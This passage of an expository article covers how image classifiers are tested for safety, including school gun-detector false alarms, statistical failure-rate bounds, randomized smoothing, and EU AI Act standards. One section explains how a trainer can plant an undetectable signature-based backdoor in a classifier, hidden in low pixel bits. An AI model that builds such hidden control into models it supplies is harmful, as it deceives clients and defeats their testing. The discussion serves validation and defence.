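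Accounts also differ on what the detector responded to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general, in a report quoted by The Banner, denied that the system took a crisp packet for a threat and pointed to the position and angle of the student's hand. Extra training pictures of shiny bags would help if the lighting was the cause, but would do little if it was the hand position. That would need pictures of people holding all sorts of things at hip level. A developer could settle the question by photographing the same pose with a bag, a phone and an empty hand.

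The inquiry found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and doesn't use a person's race or gender. Allen, who is Black, and his family still suspect bias. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule it out, because a detector can make more errors on some people than on others even if race isn't an input. For example, a dark object may stand out less against a dark hand. Testing for this means comparing false alarms across groups of people in similar poses.

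### A clarinet

On 9 December 2025, police went to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after a gun-detection system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a suspected rifle. According to the police report, which News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him that the weapon might be an instrument.

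ZeroEyes also has employees check each picture before it alerts anyone. *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports co-founder Sam Alaimo's view that sending the police was better than not sending them. He says neither the company nor the school thinks the alert was an error. The superintendent wrote that the system had worked as intended. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union explains the reviewer's decision differently. He says a person who gets a computer alert that there is a gun, and that seconds matter, will lean towards agreeing.

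If Marlow is right, the reviewer's errors aren't independent of the detector's. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alarms, and a reviewer working without alerts would wrongly accept two of them. If seeing the alerts makes the reviewer accept ten, a safety calculation based on the first figure understates the reviewer's errors by a factor of five. Reviewers therefore need to be tested with alerts, including false ones, and under the time pressure they face at work.

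Omnilert and the Baltimore County superintendent of the time likewise said that their system had done what it was designed to do. Whether that is true depends on the expected behaviour. Flagging a crisp packet is a failure if the detector is supposed to tell guns from other objects, but not if it is supposed to flag anything that might be a gun and leave people to decide. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that the product "distinguishes guns from inert objects" such as phones and hand tools, so the stricter standard is fair.

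None of the attack experiments would have predicted either alarm, but human-led testing could have, at least in principle. A person walking down a school corridor with a clarinet is not unusual, and a tester could easily describe and photograph someone holding a musical instrument like a rifle. The tester could then repeat the pictures without the camouflage costume to see how much it mattered.

### Do real attackers compute anything?

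The four-car trial shows that an attack can affect a product, but not that anyone outside a university would attempt one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who present a set of attack rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real system and a motivated attacker to which the rules apply. They accept work on future threats but think the field should give more weight to situations that already exist.

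The standard budget, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels, is a poor model of attacks on road signs. Someone standing at a junction can't adjust the pixels inside a car's camera, but can put large stickers on a sign or take it down. An attacker might prefer stickers because human drivers will still see a stop sign and won't report it missing. Even an attacker who controls every pixel, such as someone uploading a picture to a website, often has no reason to keep the change too faint to notice.

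Apruzzese and colleagues looked at what attackers do in practice and summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify a single attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world adversarial attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for a narrower claim, that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that the most practical attacks in that field are blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it.

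Both of these later papers are about programs that monitor network traffic, where an attacker has to keep the traffic working and usually can't query the detector. Pictures are easier to alter. The rooftop trial also weakens the argument that attackers lack access, because its two successful stickers needed no access to the car's software. Making them did require computing gradients, but on public models that anyone can download.

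Failing to find attackers who use computed patterns is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems, because a successful evasion leaves little trace. If a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, nobody is likely to examine the sign for such patterns, whether or not the driver brakes. A more persuasive reason to think these attackers are rare is that simple methods still seem to work against most products, which leaves attackers no reason to use elaborate ones.

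Gradients may only speed up a search that attackers could carry out without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one, and assumes that this works much like a gradient attack. Square Attack runs a similar search on images. Each round builds on the last, unlike random noise added once. If so, a developer who tests with gradients can quickly learn what a patient attacker could find. The attacker still needs many queries, however, so a query limit would stop the slow search without affecting the developer's test.

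The tests are also worth running on classifiers that no one is likely to attack. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is precisely defined and can be measured again on another classifier. It shows whether changes that should be irrelevant can control the output, which is a basic weakness in a program meant to recognise objects. It doesn't estimate how often a product will fail, though papers that open with a car missing a stop sign encourage that reading.

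### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Two alarms in three months are weak evidence that gun detectors fail often, because news reports select for the unusual. Newspapers rarely cover correct results or alerts that somebody cancels within a minute. If a gun goes undetected and nobody fires it, there is no record of the miss.

According to The Banner, Baltimore County's inspector general counted thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. The New Republic reported this as a 99% false positive rate, but some of the alerts that didn't require a call may have been correct, such as when the camera spotted a police officer's pistol. Still, it seems clear that most alerts were harmless.

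The detector could be right about almost every picture and still produce such a high share of false alerts, because guns in schools are so rare. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, a number nobody has confirmed. The inspector general put the number of cameras at 9,500. If each camera checked one picture a second for ten hours a day, 12 false alarms would be about one for every 28 million pictures. Accuracy on a test set with as many guns as umbrellas wouldn't show that most alerts in schools would be false.

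Operators occasionally report total use. In the city of Baltimore, 27 high schools use walk-through scanners made by Evolv, which aren't image classifiers but also produce false alarms. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly always for things like laptops and drink containers. School officials said the scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

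Even these figures give only half of what a safety engineer needs. They show how often the scanners raise an alarm, but not how many weapons they miss:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{weapons missed}}{\text{weapons missed} + \text{weapons detected}}$$

Nobody knows the number of weapons missed. The chief of staff of the city's schools suggested that few weapons turn up because the scanners deter people from bringing them. That may be so, but a scanner that missed every weapon would produce the same record. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that number is hard to interpret without the numbers of false alarms and misses.

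In January 2025, gun-detection software at Antioch High School in Nashville missed the gun that a student used to kill a classmate. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reported that the shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the weapon. To estimate how often its own system would miss a gun, a school could have someone carry a dummy gun past randomly chosen cameras when the building is empty, at different distances and in different light, and count the alerts. A demonstration like the one ZeroEyes held at a Florida high school in 2021 could replace this test only if someone other than the vendor chose the cameras.

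## What statistics and theory allow a passed test to prove

A school can estimate how often its gun detector misses a gun by carrying a dummy gun past randomly chosen cameras, because random selection doesn't favor cameras where the gun is easy to detect. Likewise, if the developer of an image classifier draws test images at random from actual use, even a test with no failures gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate.

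### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a classifier gets a share $p$ of the images it meets in use wrong. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure on $n$ independent inputs as $1-(1-p)^n$. The chance of a clean test is therefore $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

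If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests would be less than 5%. So $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

If a road-sign classifier labels 600 random photographs correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 0.5%. To support a limit of one in a million, it would have to label about three million photographs without an error. Checking those labels at ten seconds per photograph would take one person about four years of full-time work. A single error in $n$ photographs raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, or 0.8% for 600 photographs.

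The photographs have to be independent. A camera that films one stop sign for 20 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 600 pictures, but they only show how the classifier handles one sign on one afternoon. The sample also has to match the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of image occurs in actual use. If a carmaker collects its photographs in Spain, the limit doesn't apply to Norway.

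Even the file format can affect a test result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet network on photographs with heavy random noise. The network classified 57% correctly when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's published copies, which were compressed JPEGs. The compression damage was hard for a person to see.

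### Very low failure rates

An error rate of one in a million per image may still be too high. If a car's camera feeds its classifier ten images a second, the classifier labels 36,000 images an hour and makes an error about every 28 hours of driving. The car may be able to ignore a single wrong frame, but a developer who wants a failure rate per hour has to multiply the error rate per image by the number of images per hour.

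Butler and Finelli work through a far stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

A classifier can process stored photographs much faster than a car encounters new scenes. But a person must also look at each photograph to determine whether the classifier's answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking a program's answers often takes longer than running it.

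Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer who starts out with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

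When $t = t_0$, the chance is one half, so after 600 clean photographs there is an even chance that the next 600 will also be clean. This is compatible with the $3/n$ limit, which is 0.5% for 600 photographs, because a classifier with that failure rate would make three errors in the next 600 on average.

An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours. That person essentially has to believe this before the test starts.

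A good record on earlier projects can't justify a belief that strong. If a development method has worked in all $n$ previous projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to work next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, that probability is about 92%.

### Why retraining restarts the count

Suppose the road-sign classifier gets one of 600 photographs wrong, and the developer retrains it until it gets that photograph right. The other 599 results came from the old classifier, so they don't count as clean tests of the repaired one.

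Repairs can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit on how much worse a new fault could be than the old one. They argue that only a long run without failures can give confidence in a repair. They were writing about ordinary programs, in which a repair may change only a few lines. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so their argument should apply at least as strongly to networks.

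Running the new classifier on the same 600 photographs doesn't restore the $3/n$ limit, because they are no longer a fresh sample.

Some engineers try to avoid a fresh count by recording how long the program runs between failures as they repair it, fitting a curve to the trend, and reading off the current reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider this workable for modest goals, but found that each improvement took longer than the last. In their example, a military control program needed almost 12 times as much total test time to make its mean time to failure 3.6 times as long. The most frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

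### Why a search gives no failure rate

People who search for failures don't draw images at random, so the $3/n$ limit doesn't apply to them. To get from their results to an overall failure rate, a developer has to know how common each kind of image is:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_g P(\text{group } g)\, P(\text{error} \mid \text{group } g)$$

The topics that testers found with AdaVision failed 28.5% of the time. A topic with that failure rate adds about 0.003 percentage points to the overall error rate if it makes up one image in 10,000, and 0.285 points if it makes up one in 100. Testers usually don't know how common a topic is, and the overall error rate also includes failures in groups that nobody has found.

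The 0.003 points are negligible next to a limit of 0.5%, but they amount to 28.5 errors per million images, so this topic alone would far exceed a limit of one error per million. A random sample of 600 images would have less than a 2% chance of containing any of these errors. A search can therefore disprove a strict claim that a random sample of practical size could neither prove nor disprove.

Finding out how common a group is can be easier than measuring the classifier's errors. Weather records, for example, give some idea of how often signs are covered in snow, but there may be no comparable source for a group such as images of witches on brooms.

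### From average error to nearest error

A random sample measures average behaviour, while an attack looks for the worst case. Ford and colleagues connect the two through a classifier's error rate on images with random noise.

They begin with a classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, is flat. Suppose that a correctly labelled photograph lies at a distance $d$ from the boundary, and that someone adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every brightness value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. That part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many brightness values the picture has. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$, the error rate under noise is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and so

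$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. This is a tiny change, equivalent to changing about 3,500 brightness values by one level out of 255. In a picture with 150,528 values, the noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is, although 99% of the noisy copies get the right label.

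Reducing a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of a photograph increases the distance from the photograph to the nearest error surprisingly little. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, that distance only doubles, to 0.48. Confirming the lower rate by random sampling would take three million noisy copies of a single photograph.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several real networks. For each test picture, they measured how much noise caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples aren't surprisingly close to the original image, given how the same networks perform in noise.

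The formula is approximate. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted that the nearest image the classifier would label a miniature poodle was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the clean photograph could be further from an error.

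These results make noise a useful check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that masked their gradients, including random resizing, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. The defences' designers could have run this test without knowing how to build an adaptive attack.

The connection doesn't extend to every natural change. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved average accuracy over a set of common corruptions, but under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained network got 55% right and an ordinary one got 85%. The adversarially trained network also did much worse in fog.

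### Between the average and the worst case

For a single photograph, an attack asks whether any change within the budget causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave the label correct:

$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = P\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a random change of size up to $\gamma$, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. By sampling these changes, the tester can estimate how often the classifier still gives the right label, and the $3/n$ rule applies again. If 600 noisy copies of a photograph all get the right label, the true share of correct labels is above 99.5% with 95% confidence.

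*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 models. A different Zhang led the re-examination of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The table shows three versions of the same network on CIFAR-10. A limit of 0.03 is roughly the usual 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | At 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
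| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack made the ordinary network misclassify every picture, while random noise at 0.03 rarely changed its label. Harmful changes evidently exist for every picture but are a small share of the possible changes. The errors from random noise were also spread unevenly, and for about nine in ten pictures, at most 1% of random changes caused an error.

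Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and they cautiously suggest that those methods may have little practical need. That suggestion seems too strong, because their measure leaves out every picture that the network gets wrong before any noise is added. Leaving these out is reasonable, since consistently giving the wrong answer isn't a strength, but it means the measure doesn't show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

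Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of pictures each network gets right both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this is 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the noise-trained one and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the estimates are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%, which moves the adversarially trained network from last to first. A developer who expects only faint random noise would do better with the ordinary or noise-trained network.

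Probabilistic robustness could predict failures in use if the random changes resembled those that occur in camera images. Zhang and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, which do not resemble real changes such as snow.

### Certificates from noise

Sampling can also produce a guarantee about the worst case, if the developer is willing to change how the classifier answers. In randomised smoothing, the program adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the label that wins the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than

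$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. Here $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes, and $p_B$ is an upper limit on the share of any other label. If $p_B$ is simply $1-p_A$, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels all 300 noisy copies of a stop sign "stop sign". By the $3/n$ rule, the other labels together have at most 1% of the votes, so $p_A$ is at least 0.99. The certified radius is then $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16.

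The proof uses the worst classifier for the defender among all those that give "stop sign" at least 99% of the votes. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance $r$, it still gives "stop sign" a share of $\Phi(2.326 - r/0.5)$. The share is 91% after a move of 0.5 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where the label could flip. Ford and colleagues' formula comes from the same geometry. The number it gives is the distance to the nearest error if the boundary is flat, and a distance within which the label can't change if the classifier is smoothed.

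The guarantee depends on a sample, so it comes with a confidence level. At 95%, a developer who certifies thousands of pictures could issue many false certificates. At 99.9%, the same radius of 1.16 would need about 690 unanimous votes instead of 300. At 95% confidence, increasing the number of unanimous votes 100 times, from 300 to 30,000, extends the radius by only 60%, to 1.86.

The certificate covers the voting procedure, not the original classifier, so the product has to run the vote too. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a car has little time to classify hundreds of noisy copies of every frame. Running the vote also lets the product compute a radius for each new picture as it arrives, since this doesn't require the correct label, and a small radius could serve as a warning.

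Cohen and colleagues report the following results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate at the given distance.

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger distances need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several theoretical results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

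These distances are also short compared with the usual attack budget. A change of 4/255 at every value of an ImageNet picture has a length of 6.1, over five times the radius of 1.16 in the stop sign example. A certificate of this kind therefore can't be compared directly with a robust accuracy at 4/255.

The ImageNet figures date from 2019, and methods have improved since. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares methods on handwritten digits. Plain smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified 69.0% of the digits at a distance of 0.75, and SmoothMix, a newer training method, certified 96.9%. No method with that noise level certified any digit at a distance of 1.0, probably because there were too few votes. Certifying that distance would need about 95,000 unanimous votes even at 95% confidence.

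Another improvement is to remove most of the noise before classifying. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the program adds noise to the picture, removes most of it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The classifier needs no special training, so developers can use the best one available. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from a network with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. It reports that taking a vote among several cleaned copies raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. A likely reason is that voting makes right answers more consistent on easy pictures and wrong answers more consistent on hard ones.

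### Exact verification

Exact verification determines, without sampling, whether any change to a picture within a given budget alters the network's label. This is possible in principle because many networks consist of simple units that output either zero or their input. If it is known which of the two each unit outputs, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and finding the worst change is easy.

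The number of cases to check can double with each unit that a permitted change could switch on or off. With 50 such units, there are up to $2^{50}$ cases, or about a quadrillion. Verification programs rule out many cases at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this growth for every network.

Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early system from 2010 that handled a single layer with fewer than a dozen units. By 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had reached networks with about 100,000 internal values, but only if developers had trained them in a way that limited what they could learn. An ImageNet picture alone has more brightness values than that. The tools have presumably improved since then, but large networks are probably still difficult.

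Conservative methods are faster because they calculate a range for each internal value instead of considering every case. They never certify a picture wrongly, but they may fail to certify one that is safe. Suppose two units both output $x$, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges calculates that it could be anything from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

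### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the label won't change within a given radius of the image, but the label may be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a snowy stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate for that label can still be valid. A program that labels every picture "stop sign" would have an unlimited radius everywhere. Certified accuracy addresses this by counting only correct labels, but someone has to supply the correct labels to compare against.

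Changes outside the budget aren't covered either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Bridge engineers allow for this by building bridges stronger than the calculation requires. A developer can similarly certify a larger radius, but even a large radius doesn't cover a sign turned sideways.

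Random sampling and certification together can cover both future pictures and every small change to them, which neither method can do alone. If a developer draws 600 pictures at random from actual use, and the classifier labels and certifies all of them correctly, then with 95% confidence at most 0.5% of future pictures from the same source will lack a correct, certified label. The certificates themselves need a stricter confidence level. ImageNet classifiers fall far short of this result, since about half the test pictures lack a correct, certified label at a distance of 0.5.

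### Flaws that no efficient test can find

All of this assumes that nobody built the classifier to pass its tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a company training a classifier for a client can secretly keep a way to control it. The company can do this with any classifier, and no efficient test based on queries can tell the altered version from the original.

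The construction uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a picture, the signature could be stored in the lowest bit of a few thousand brightness values, changing each value by at most one level. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and outputs whatever label the company wants. Otherwise, the classifier works normally.

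Someone with the secret key can change any picture almost invisibly to make the classifier give it any label they choose. Without the key, finding even one picture on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

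The $3/n$ limit still holds for such a classifier. Valid signatures almost never occur by chance in ordinary use, so the failure rate there is as low as the sample suggests. But the sample doesn't represent pictures made by someone with the key.

Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under the usual training method. An engineer who inspects the network might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it. For two simple types of network with a single hidden layer, the researchers also built flaws that, under further cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the parameters can detect. To plant these flaws, the trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

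Smoothing gives some protection because random noise disrupts a delicate signature. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any original classifier, so a certificate holds even if a malicious company built the classifier. But the certificate covers only changes within the certified radius, and a company that knows the noise level can design a flaw that responds to larger ones.

The theorem covers only flaws that a trainer plants on purpose and keeps a key to, so it doesn't imply that ordinary classifiers contain them. Nothing suggests that normal training produces a signature check by accident. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding ordinary adversarial examples through testing, since anyone can compute those without a key. The emoji and fork triggers in the red-teaming experiments were also planted, but they had no cryptographic protection, and people found some of them.

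The theorem gives no new reason to doubt a passed test if the developer trained the classifier in-house with trustworthy software and random numbers. But a carmaker that buys a classifier from a supplier can't rule out a planted flaw with any number of queries, so it also needs evidence about how the supplier trained the classifier.

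## What safety standards and law ask of these tests

A carmaker that has tested a classifier and knows how the supplier trained it still has to show that the car is safe. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Laws and industry standards affect what goes into that argument, but they leave most decisions about testing a classifier to the developer.

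### Where a test result enters a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. Suppose the broad claim is that a car will rarely drive through a stop sign. The narrower claims might be:

- Classifier: it misses at most one stop sign in 200 in dry daylight, because it made no errors on 600 randomly chosen photographs.
- Data: the photographs match the roads and conditions in which the car will drive.
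- Monitoring: the car detects snow and darkness, and stops relying on the classifier.
- Fallback: a map of known stop signs catches nine in ten of the signs the classifier misses.

The test result supports only the first claim, and it means little if the second is false. If all four are true and the map's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the car misses at most one stop sign in 2,000. At ten stop signs an hour, it could still miss one every 200 hours.

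Stress tests are useful in other parts of the argument. If a tester finds that the classifier fails in snow, the engineers know that the monitor has to detect snow. A successful attack can refute a claim that the classifier resists tampering.

Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of a whole system. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing both the whole system and the learned component, because testing the component alone can miss risks that arise when it interacts with other parts. The school gun alert was a failure of this kind, since it led to a police call after reviewers had cancelled it.

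### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which presumably include snow on a sign, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and explicitly names adversarial examples, calling for measures against them "where appropriate".

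Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and names no test. Developers have to declare their system's accuracy and the metric they used, but a system with a declared accuracy of 99% could still misread 40% of snowy signs. Under the article, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will inform the standards and benchmarks.

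The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement or education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates.

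The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat lane assistance in cars as a safety component, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. But Article 2(2) of the original EU AI Act exempts cars and aircraft from most of its duties, including Article 15, and leaves lawmakers to add similar requirements to the laws on those vehicles. A skin-cancer classifier sold as a medical device is therefore a better example than a stop-sign reader of what Article 15 covers.

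### Standards that are still in draft

Detailed requirements are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, a developer has to argue from the general wording of Article 15 that its system complies.

The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (*General FAQ*). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that October they announced exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was available, according to European Parliament Research. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about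 the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity and is the draft most relevant to adversarial attacks. It has sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. Developers would therefore have to think about a threat model, which Article 15 doesn't mention. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it probably doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy for each type of product. Developers may use other measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation.

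The draft also states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that its measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. This is sensible, given how many defences have failed when properly attacked. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

The draft's definition of adversarial examples covers only small perturbations, so it may leave out the stickers on the stop sign. Its definition of model evasion does include them, because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

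Snow isn't an attack, so the cybersecurity draft doesn't cover it. Snow might come under prEN 18281, a draft on evaluating computer vision systems. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18281 Artificial Intelligence* describes requirements for how developers implement the metrics and for the technical resources they use, and guidance on choosing and interpreting evaluation methods. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* gives the planned publication date of prEN 18281 as 3 March 2027.

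It is less clear which standard will cover robustness to natural changes. An older data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness". Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), published in July, lists the same number as a standard on transparency. None of the 17 European drafts on the July sheet has robustness in its title, but the sheet includes only the major drafts out of 35 in development, so the subject may have moved to another document. Developers can currently see much more of what the EU will expect on attacks than on natural changes such as bad weather.

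### International standards on neural networks and cars

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background on existing assessment methods, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), so it doesn't set a pass mark. Part 2 covers the use of formal methods, which include exact verification. A developer who uses them still has to decide which changes to the image the proof should cover.

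Older car safety standards such as ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions, like a broken sensor. A classifier that misses a snowy stop sign isn't malfunctioning in this sense, because every part works as designed. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from limited performance or an incomplete specification. Human-led testing fits this standard well, since a failure group is a performance limit that somebody has found and described.

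ISO 21448 doesn't settle how to test for such limits, though. Bensalem and colleagues complain that current guidelines and standards offer only high-level principles and leave concrete methods open to interpretation. More specific documents may follow. The Luxembourg data sheet lists two ISO/IEC series still in development, one on functional safety and AI and the other on testing AI.

### Classifier errors beside permitted failure rates

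Some older standards do set numerical limits on failure rates. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compares these limits with the error rates of image classifiers. IEC 61508, which applies across industries, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that operates only occasionally, level 1 permits failure in up to one use in ten, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 permits up to one failure in 10,000 uses.

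Bensalem and colleagues connect this measure to a classifier's error rate. If $\text{Op}(x)$ is the probability of meeting image $x$ in use, the probability of failure on a random demand is

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y(x)]\;\text{Op}(x)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the classifier's label $f(x)$ differs from the correct label $y(x)$, and 0 otherwise. The result is the error rate under the operational profile. It weights all errors equally, so confusing two dog breeds counts as much as missing a stop sign.

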